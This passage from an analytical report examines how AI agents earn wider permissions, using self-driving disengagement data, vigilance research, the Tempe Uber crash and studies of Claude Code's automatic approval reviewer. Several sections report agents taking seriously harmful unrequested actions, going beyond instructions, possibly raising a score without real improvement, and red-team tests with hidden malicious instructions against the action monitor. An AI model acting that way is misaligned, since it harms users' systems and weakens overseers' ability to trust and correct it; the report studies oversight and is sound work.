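The score also depends on what counts as a disengagement. If the company reports only the takeovers that its engineers later judge necessary, the cautious driver's score improves from 2,000 miles to 10,000 with no change to the car. A company can also improve its score by testing on quiet suburban roads instead of downtown, where it would learn more. Zhao and colleagues warn that relying on disengagement rates gives companies a reason to improve the rate instead of the car's safety.

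Individual disengagements are still worth studying, since many are near misses and engineers can learn what to fix from them. Waymo, for example, replays takeovers in a simulator, which relies on the details of each case rather than the total number.

### A falling trend doesn't cover the latest update

Disengagements have become rarer as the software has improved. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's reports to forecast future disengagements. They consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

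The trend in disengagement counts reflects changes in both the software and the people watching it. A driver who has come to trust the car may intervene less often, including when intervention is needed.

The other problem is that even with perfect drivers, the model can't anticipate a serious new fault in an update. If each of the last five updates halved the number of disengagements, the model will predict another halving for the sixth, whether or not the sixth contains such a fault. The prediction will change only after failures start to appear, but the company has to decide about the sixth version before then. This is also a reason to distrust the condition in *The Digital Apprentice* that an agent's correction rate must be falling.

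Zhao and colleagues think the trend could provide prior confidence for their Bayesian method. Someone would first have to remove the unnecessary takeovers from the data, find the dangerous moments nobody noticed, and check that the model's very confident predictions usually come true.

According to the California DMV, the state's 2026 rules now require companies to report system failures, vehicles that get stuck, hard braking and miles driven, along with more information about collisions. The DMV's announcement doesn't mention disengagements, though some of them may count as system failures.

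The new measures improve on the old ones because they also work for cars with nobody at the wheel. Hard-braking counts are still easy to misread, because braking hard is sometimes the right response, and a company could lower its count by making its cars brake too gently. The mileage requirement may be the most valuable, since a crash count is hard to interpret without knowing the miles driven.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

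Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its own crash data come from the reports that NHTSA requires. The human data come from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police.

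Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human mileage total includes both cars' miles, so both cars have to count. Counting the collision only once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

On this basis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than average drivers would have had over the same distance, whoever was at fault. The reduction varies widely by crash type.

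| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

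Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo is still right to count crashes regardless of fault, because a car that brakes unexpectedly can cause a rear-end crash that gets blamed on the driver behind.

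Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, about three instead of 58. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe fit Waymo's definition, so they are probably two of the three.

Results for a single city can be much less certain. According to Waymo's June post, its cars had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2. But a typical driver would have had about a 30% chance of having none. Those miles were enough to show a statistically significant reduction in ordinary injury crashes.

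### Objections to the comparison

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The adjustment is easy to criticize because it raises the estimated crash rate for human drivers and relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. It matters more for Waymo's claim in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Without the adjustment, that figure would be closer to 510.

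Analysts have also pointed out that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo replies that it compares them with people driving in the same areas. That is a good answer for city streets, but the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven into construction zones, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day. Late-night driving is more dangerous, so if its cars drive more at night than people do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

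Waymo's injury figures are lower partly because some of its cars are empty, so nobody inside can get hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in crashes serious enough to report to police had no passengers. Waymo answers that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%, so empty seats can't account for most of the difference in injuries.

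The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

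Waymo's employees helped write most of this research. The methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data, but the IIHS study is a better answer to concerns about bias. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, so they didn't have to estimate how many crashes people don't report. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

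The IIHS results vary more between cities. Reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin they were 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The human crash rate used as a benchmark in San Francisco depends heavily on how it is calculated. Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS at 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy streets, whereas IIHS uses the whole urban area. The two methods also give different rates for Waymo's own cars, so the estimated reductions in injury crashes are closer than the benchmarks, at 90% by Waymo's figures and 76% by IIHS's. Both show a clear benefit, but its size is uncertain.

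IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

Even so, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on ordinary city streets. But most of it came after Waymo had removed its safety drivers, so it can support later expansions but could not have justified the first driverless trips. Waymo says it uses these comparisons to check its earlier decisions and relies on its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough.

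### Tesla's million miles

Tesla's published record is much thinner. Even if the million driverless miles it had reported by September 2026 included no injury crashes, they would show only that its injury-crash rate was probably below three per million miles. IIHS puts the human rate in Austin at 1.42, so Tesla would need about 2.1 million miles without an injury crash to show that its cars are no worse. Its fleet has grown so quickly that it could soon drive that far, if it hasn't already. But the total won't be enough for a comparison with human drivers unless Tesla also says where the cars drove and whether staff in a trailing car could intervene.

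Tesla has to report crashes to NHTSA, as Waymo does, but no national rule requires either company to report its mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles for each area and a list of the crashes it counts. Teoh and colleagues say that other companies release little or no mileage, so they could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. (Their data end in 2024, before Tesla's robotaxi service began.)

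Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company, stopped driverless operations in October 2023. IIHS counted 38 reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars that year and 16 involving Waymo's, but without Cruise's mileage, it couldn't tell whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous or had just driven farther. Outsiders will have the same difficulty with Tesla's crash reports until Tesla publishes its mileage by city and month, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

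## How well do human supervisors watch a system that rarely fails?

People are poor at watching for rare failures. They miss more as the watch goes on, and they miss a larger share when failures are rarer. Reviewers may therefore find few mistakes because they have stopped noticing them, and an agent may be promoted as a result.

### Mackworth's clock experiments

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the task he designed to imitate their work. A clock hand moved around a plain white background in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers had to report every double jump during a two-hour watch. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and then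 declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Trying harder doesn't seem to prevent the decline in vigilance. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people found it difficult to get through more than two hours of the clock test without mistakes. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review about 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement* and report that when Mackworth urged people to be especially attentive, it had no effect. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced the decline and sometimes removed it. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced it.

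Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, want to be surer before they report one, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate note that researchers have recently challenged the first explanation.

### Why rare mistakes are easier to miss

A reluctance to report doubtful signals would also help explain why people miss a larger share of signals when they are rare. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to say when one was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When these rows were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that they had become more reluctant to say "yes", though they may have been able to see the difference as well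 as before.

This can be a sensible way to behave. Suppose an employee at the refund shop gets an impression of how suspicious each draft refund looks. Impressions of good and bad refunds follow bell curves of equal width, and the average bad refund looks two standard deviations more suspicious than the average good one. If a share *p* of refunds is bad, the employee will make the fewest wrong decisions by rejecting only those that look more suspicious than the average good refund by at least

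1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) standard deviations.

| Share of refunds that are bad | Bad refunds the employee catches | Good refunds the employee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 76% | 10% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 2% | Almost none |

The employee can tell good refunds from bad ones equally well in every row. When bad refunds are rare, most suspicious-looking refunds are good, so an employee who wants to be right as often as possible approves them.

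Real employees don't do this calculation, and the shop would not want them to treat both kinds of error alike. If the shop considers approving a bad refund 50 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best policy at a 2% failure rate catches 84% of bad refunds. But it also rejects 16% of good ones, and someone has to deal with those customers.

Another problem is automation complacency, which can affect someone who has just started a shift. It means paying too little attention to an automated system and its output, typically because the system rarely fails (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010, cited in the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*). Researchers have found it in air traffic control, in aircraft crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. Supervision is therefore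 likely to get worse as an agent improves during its probation.

### The Tempe crash

The NTSB's report covers a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving, and the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone.

The safety driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have prevented the collision.

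Uber would have found no warning in the driver's record. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had never been reprimanded, and had earned a reward for her performance a few months earlier. But investigators found no sign that anyone had ever looked at the in-car video of her. Managers rarely checked these videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, in 11 months they identified 18 drivers who had broken the company's phone rules.

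Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. When a new tablet made this easier, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. In a staged deployment, this change would count as a promotion, since the software got more exposure and less supervision. Uber based the change on a better way of taking notes, which is not evidence of how well the software drove or how well one person could watch it.

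The other protection was Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber's engineers had set to switch off whenever their software was driving. They feared the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its system avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulated sensors worked perfectly.

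Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, in case of a false alarm, and it alerted the driver only after that second. The design therefore depended on the driver when she was least likely to be ready.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors. It recommended that:

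- NHTSA require a safety report from every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads, and check whether the company monitors its drivers adequately;
- Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test, with a plan for inattentive drivers that experts would review;
- the association of state motor vehicle administrators encourage other states to do the same;
- Uber finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

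These measures would make a company think about inattention before testing starts, but they don't specify how many failures a supervisor has to catch. Anyone who relies on the supervisor's record needs to know that number.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how well people supervise an AI agent. In a test environment, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

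Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. An automatic check that uses an AI model to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check did equally well throughout.

Adding the testers to the automatic check would hardly have helped. They rejected only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. If the testers had been as good at catching those commands as the rest, they would have rejected about 16, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

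Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in a post announcing that automatic approval would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving a bad command. Programmers may be more careful with a company's live database, but they may also be busier.

The decline during a session is also less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests before seeing the planted command may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

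The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the automatic check blocked in this study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on commands from the company's own staff, in which the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

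Despite these limits, 13.6% is low enough that a company should measure how many mistakes its own reviewers catch, rather than assume they catch most of them.

### How missed mistakes improve an agent's record

Suppose the shop promotes its agent if employees correct fewer than 1% of 2,000 draft refunds, and the agent gets 2% of them wrong, or 40. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's study to these refunds and compares them with the rate of an invented careful reviewer.

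| Reviewer | Share of mistakes caught | Corrections | Recorded correction rate | Promotion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 90% | 36 | 1.8% | No |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 7 | 0.34% | Yes |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 5 | 0.27% | Yes |
| Tester after 50 requests | 5% | 2 | 0.1% | Yes |

Replacing the careful reviewer with the average tester improves the agent's record more than sixfold, although the agent is the same. Adding more refunds to the record would not fix this.

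*The Digital Apprentice* requires a falling correction rate for promotion, but that rate also falls when a reviewer's attention fades. Fading attention can exaggerate real progress too. If the agent's failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, and employees who used to catch half of its mistakes now catch a quarter, the recorded rate falls from 1% to 0.25%, which makes a twofold improvement look fourfold.

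If the shop promotes the agent based on the average tester's record but keeps the same refund limit, customers may hardly notice. About 35 of the 40 wrong refunds already went out under supervision, and all 40 will go out without it. The greater danger is that the shop will use the record to justify a $500 limit, where each mistake can cost ten times as much.

### Planting mistakes to test the reviewers

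Airports test their baggage screeners with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The shop could mix refunds it knows are wrong into the agent's drafts and count how many of the wrong ones its employees reject.

The shop could then correct the agent's record by dividing the recorded failure rate by the share of planted mistakes that employees caught. If they catch 7 out of 50, or 14%, a recorded rate of 0.27% suggests a true failure rate of about 2%. But with only 50 planted cases, the employees' real catch rate could be anywhere from 7% to 26%, which puts the agent's failure rate between about 1% and 4%. The shop would need several hundred planted cases for a reasonably precise estimate.

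Planting mistakes may also help employees find real ones, because it makes mistakes less rare and lets the shop give feedback. If one real refund in 500 is wrong and the shop adds one planted mistake for every 50 real refunds, employees will see a mistake about once in 46 refunds. The disk experiment suggests that they would then catch a larger share of mistakes but also reject more good refunds. Mackworth's results support giving feedback. Neither experiment involved AI agents. *The Digital Apprentice* recommends periodic planted checks, but its pilot did not test them.

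The planted mistakes have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are too obvious, employees will catch most of them, and the shop will overestimate its reviewers. The payment system must also block any planted refund that an employee approves. AWS's honeypots test the agent rather than its reviewers.

### Shorter shifts, second reviewers and cameras

Mackworth's experiments are the best evidence for breaks, and they suggest that breaks should be early and frequent. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a compulsory break after two. These limits probably help with tiredness, but the performance of Mackworth's observers fell most steeply within the first half hour.

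Breaks would do little for a supervisor who was inattentive from the start. The Tempe driver had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, and investigators ruled out fatigue. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so a break that fully restored their early performance would still leave them missing most of the commands.

Uber also put a second person back in each car. Two reviewers working independently would together catch 75% of mistakes if each caught half, but only 25% if each caught 13.6%. Both figures are optimistic, because people tend to overlook the same things and may each rely on the other to be careful. A stronger reason for a second person is that few drivers would watch television next to a colleague. The NTSB likewise describes the second employee as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities as well as another pair of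 eyes.

Uber's new cameras sound a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. They would very likely have caught the Tempe driver, who looked down for three seconds or more seven times in the three minutes before the crash. But a camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. The shop could record how long employees spend on each refund and whether they open the customer's photographs. An approval after one second is a bad sign, but an employee who knows about the timer can wait ten seconds without examining the refund any further.

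The NTSB concluded only that the second employee and the cameras began to address the problem. Its report has no figures on how many more software failures the drivers caught afterwards.

### Checking fewer refunds properly

Another option is to have employees check a random sample thoroughly instead of looking at everything. If 20 of 1,000 refunds are wrong (a 2% failure rate), employees who glance at all of them and catch 13.6% of the mistakes will find about three. If they thoroughly check a random 100 and catch 90% of the mistakes in that sample, they will find about two.

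Sampling therefore prevents slightly fewer bad refunds in this example, but gives a much better estimate of how many there are. The estimated failure rate is about 1.8% from the sample, which is close to the truth, and 0.27% from the glances. The estimate matters more when deciding whether to promote the agent. The shop would have to combine many samples, since a single group of 100 might contain no mistakes or five. With 2,000 thorough checks, the estimate would usually fall between 1.2% and 2.4%.

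This only works if the checks are thorough. The employee should look up the order and work out the right refund before seeing the agent's answer, which makes it harder to agree with the agent out of habit. The shop should also check every refund where a mistake would be serious, even those outside the sample.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because approving a plan is a single decision about the whole task, while requests to run commands can interrupt a programmer hundreds of times a day.

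But the two rates don't show that people are better at spotting danger in a plan than in a command. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. People can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. To compare the two kinds of review, Anthropic would have to plant dangerous plans the way it planted dangerous commands.

An agent may also depart from the plan its user approved. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one company, about how they supervise programming agents. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. Several judged the finished work largely by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. The sample is too small to show how common this practice is, but the assumption is risky, since one developer complained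 that an agent could forget an important decision within hours and make a different one.

The shop can reduce this risk by having software enforce the parts of a plan that it can check. For example, the agent might propose to refund 40 customers $30 each for a delayed shipment. An employee reviews the list once instead of deciding on each refund separately, and the payment system then accepts only one payment of up to $30 to each of those customers. The agent has to ask again before it can pay anyone else.

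## How do companies widen the permissions of AI agents in practice?

Companies mostly give their AI agents short tasks and have people check the results. When they widen an agent's permissions, they tend to base the decision on how much damage an action could do, and they rarely publish what record the agent needed first. Individual programmers often widen permissions faster and can remove most checks with a single setting.

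### What deployed agents may do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents already in pilot or production use. Of the 60 agents with data on how many steps they run before a person intervenes, 68% run for at most ten and 47% for fewer than five.

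Stopping early limits how far errors can build up. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, cutting a 20-step task to ten steps raises the chance of completing it without a mistake from 36% to about 60%.

Most of the interviewed teams also fix the order of their agent's steps. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in live systems and writes bug reports, but it cannot change the systems. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in an isolated test environment.

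People also do most of the checking. Pan and colleagues report that 74% of deployed agents rely on human evaluation, but only 31 respondents answered that question, so the true share could plausibly be between 57% and 86%. About half use another AI model as a judge, often alongside people. In two of the interviewed teams, the judge gives each output a confidence score, and experts check the low-scoring outputs plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The refund shop could copy this and use the random sample to test whether the judge's high scores are justified.

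Employees are the main users of 52% of the agents. Interviewed teams said they release agents internally first because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby.

The survey is a snapshot, so it can't show how many of these agents later got wider permissions. Pan and colleagues suspect that companies may deliberately keep human checks as part of the design. If so, many of these agents have already reached the last stage their owners intend and aren't on probation. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry.

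### Why pilots stall

Larger companies are using agents more widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, according to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA*.

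These figures measure how widely companies use agents more than what the agents are permitted to do, since a company may be scaling an agent that can only read documents. They also don't show what share of pilots reach production, because a company that expanded one agent and abandoned nine would count as scaling.

About one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. ITPro also cites research by Accenture that found companies change their processes more slowly than they adopt AI.

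In Pan and colleagues' survey of people who build agents, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Many teams also find reliability hard to measure. Three-quarters of those interviewed had no set of test tasks with known answers, and for some, building one took months of collecting and labelling data.

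Delayed feedback makes this worse. A team with an insurance agent may learn about a mistake only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is late, and the refund shop may wait weeks for a customer to complain. Programmers can compile and test an agent's code within minutes, which probably helps explain why they have gone furthest with agents. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public programming interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

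### How programmers come to approve everything

A February 2026 Anthropic study of how people supervise Claude Code found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, Anthropic's text republished by The Greek Courier).

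Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the same figures could arise even if no one's trust had changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of new users are enthusiasts who approve everything in 40% of their sessions from the first day, while the rest do so in 15% of theirs. The average for new users is then 20%. If only the enthusiasts stay for 750 sessions, the average among remaining users rises to 40%, even though no user's approval habits have changed.

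People who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The interruption figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. If the approval figures do too, anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged at least five a day.

Habit probably explains some of the increase too. Anthropic reported in August that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

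Some users may also have granted more than they realised. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules, for example, allow anything that runs through the programming language Python. Because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every command, even though they look narrower. A scheme that counted approved tools would therefore treat such a rule as a small promotion, even though it gives the agent nearly full permissions.

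The case for earned trust is better than these figures suggest. By the rule of three, 750 sessions without a serious mistake would put the rate of such mistakes below 0.4% per session, at 95% confidence. That is a respectable record if the user would have noticed a mistake and the agent stayed the same. But Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list three new Claude models between mid-October 2025 and early February 2026, so a user with 750 sessions may well have changed models during that time.

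The interruptions are weak evidence that experienced users watch closely. Users interrupted to give missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they correct Claude or add context in only about 3% of turns.

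Developers can still supervise an agent whose actions are approved automatically. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result afterwards. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky if the tests miss a fault or the agent wrote them.

Following the same users over time would help separate these explanations, especially by showing what they do after Claude makes a serious mistake. Someone who has been weighing the agent's record should go back to approving more actions manually, at least for similar tasks, while someone acting out of habit probably won't.

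### Harder tasks get less oversight

People oversee agents less closely on complex tasks. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

A cautious designer would want closer oversight of complex tasks, but these involve many more steps, and few people will approve hundreds of them. Most of the agents' actions are also low-risk and reversible, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so less oversight may often be reasonable. But an average over all actions gives little information about the few irreversible ones, which need a separate limit.

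Anthropic argues that people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. It cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026.

The comparison is a poor guide to how much freedom to give an agent. Forty-five minutes of Claude's time may cover several hours of a person's work, so the gap between the two figures could be smaller than it looks. An agent that fails half the time on five-hour tasks may be worth using, but someone still needs to check its work.

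### Auto mode, from preview to default

Before March 2026, Claude Code's users could approve each file change and shell command, write their own rules, or turn off the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced another option, in which a second AI model reviews actions and blocks the ones it classifies as risky. After a block, Claude looks for another way to do the task. If the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

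Anthropic widened access in steps.

| When in 2026 | Who | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| March | Team plan | Optional research preview; an administrator had to allow it |
| 14 August | Pro, Max and Team plans | Default for new Claude Code sessions |
| Late October | Most other Claude apps on the same three plans | Planned default for new sessions |
| By late November | All plans, including business customers | Default for Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor |

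The March details about administrators come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). When Anthropic announced the August change, the head of Claude Code said that he and his team had used only auto mode for many months, according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the remaining exceptions. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start with manual approval. So do automated runs. Since nobody is there to approve actions during these runs, Claude Code sensibly refuses any that need approval unless the programmer has arranged for it in advance.

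Anthropic's advice became less cautious over the same period. In March it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By August it recommended manual review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

Auto mode gives the agent more freedom if the user had been approving every command, and less if the user had turned off the checks. It also suspends the overly broad Python rules while it is on. But users who had already chosen a different default kept it unless they agreed to switch, so the people who most needed the extra check might not have gotten it.

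### What justified the promotion

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user who approves commands by hand. That is the right comparison for choosing between the two, but Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed that average users are a low standard for safety. A company also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Anthropic published no risk limit that auto mode had to meet.

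Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence because the improvement on unseen attacks shows that Anthropic had done more than patch the examples it was given.

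Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, attacked three recent Claude models with hidden malicious instructions. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models with the permission checks off, so the test could show almost no improvement from auto mode.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. An AI model graded the sessions, and "seriously harmful" meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

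The two modes are hard to compare because users choose which one to use. If they switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is safer. Engineers at two of Anthropic's customers describe doing something like this. Anthropic's finding that auto mode users produce about 25% more finished code changes has a similar weakness, because keen programmers may both adopt new features sooner and write more code.

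Anthropic could have answered both questions better with a canary release, making auto mode the default for a random 5% of users in July and comparing them with everyone else. It reports no such trial, although it had enough users to run one.

### What three companies still check by hand

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at three companies use auto mode. Anthropic published the article to accompany the August change, so it presumably chose satisfied customers.

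| Company | What agents do without step-by-step approval | What an engineer there keeps under control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro (self-driving technology) | Write code and run experiments overnight | Reviews of colleagues' code |
| Gusto (business software) | Work across code repositories and compile daily notes | Every action on live infrastructure |
| Garner Health (health technology) | Research, write code and use connected company systems | Messages to other people |

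Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, had started building a similar system before auto mode existed. In his version, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Zhou now uses auto mode for all his coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes.

Nuro's overnight agents try to raise the scores the company uses to evaluate its driving software. A clear score lets an agent work for hours without asking anyone whether it is making progress. But an agent might find a change that raises the score without improving the driving, so someone has to check the result in the morning.

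Gusto reports that auto mode had blocked something in roughly 10% of one team's sessions since mid-May, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The figure has the same problem as a disengagement count. It doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through, and blocking harmless actions more often would raise the figure.

Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February and later made auto mode their default. This greatly increased its exposure to risk, though the company says standard workflows and detailed usage records made it confident. Knowing how many mistakes those records showed would be more reassuring.

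None of the three companies gives a threshold that an agent had to meet, error rates before and after the change, or an example of permissions it later took back. Their engineers mostly set permissions according to how much damage an agent could do, as Dayos did with its IT agent. The refund shop's agent handles customers and money from the start, so the shop can't give it as much freedom as these programmers give their agents without also adopting stricter limits.

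### When the supplier changes the permissions

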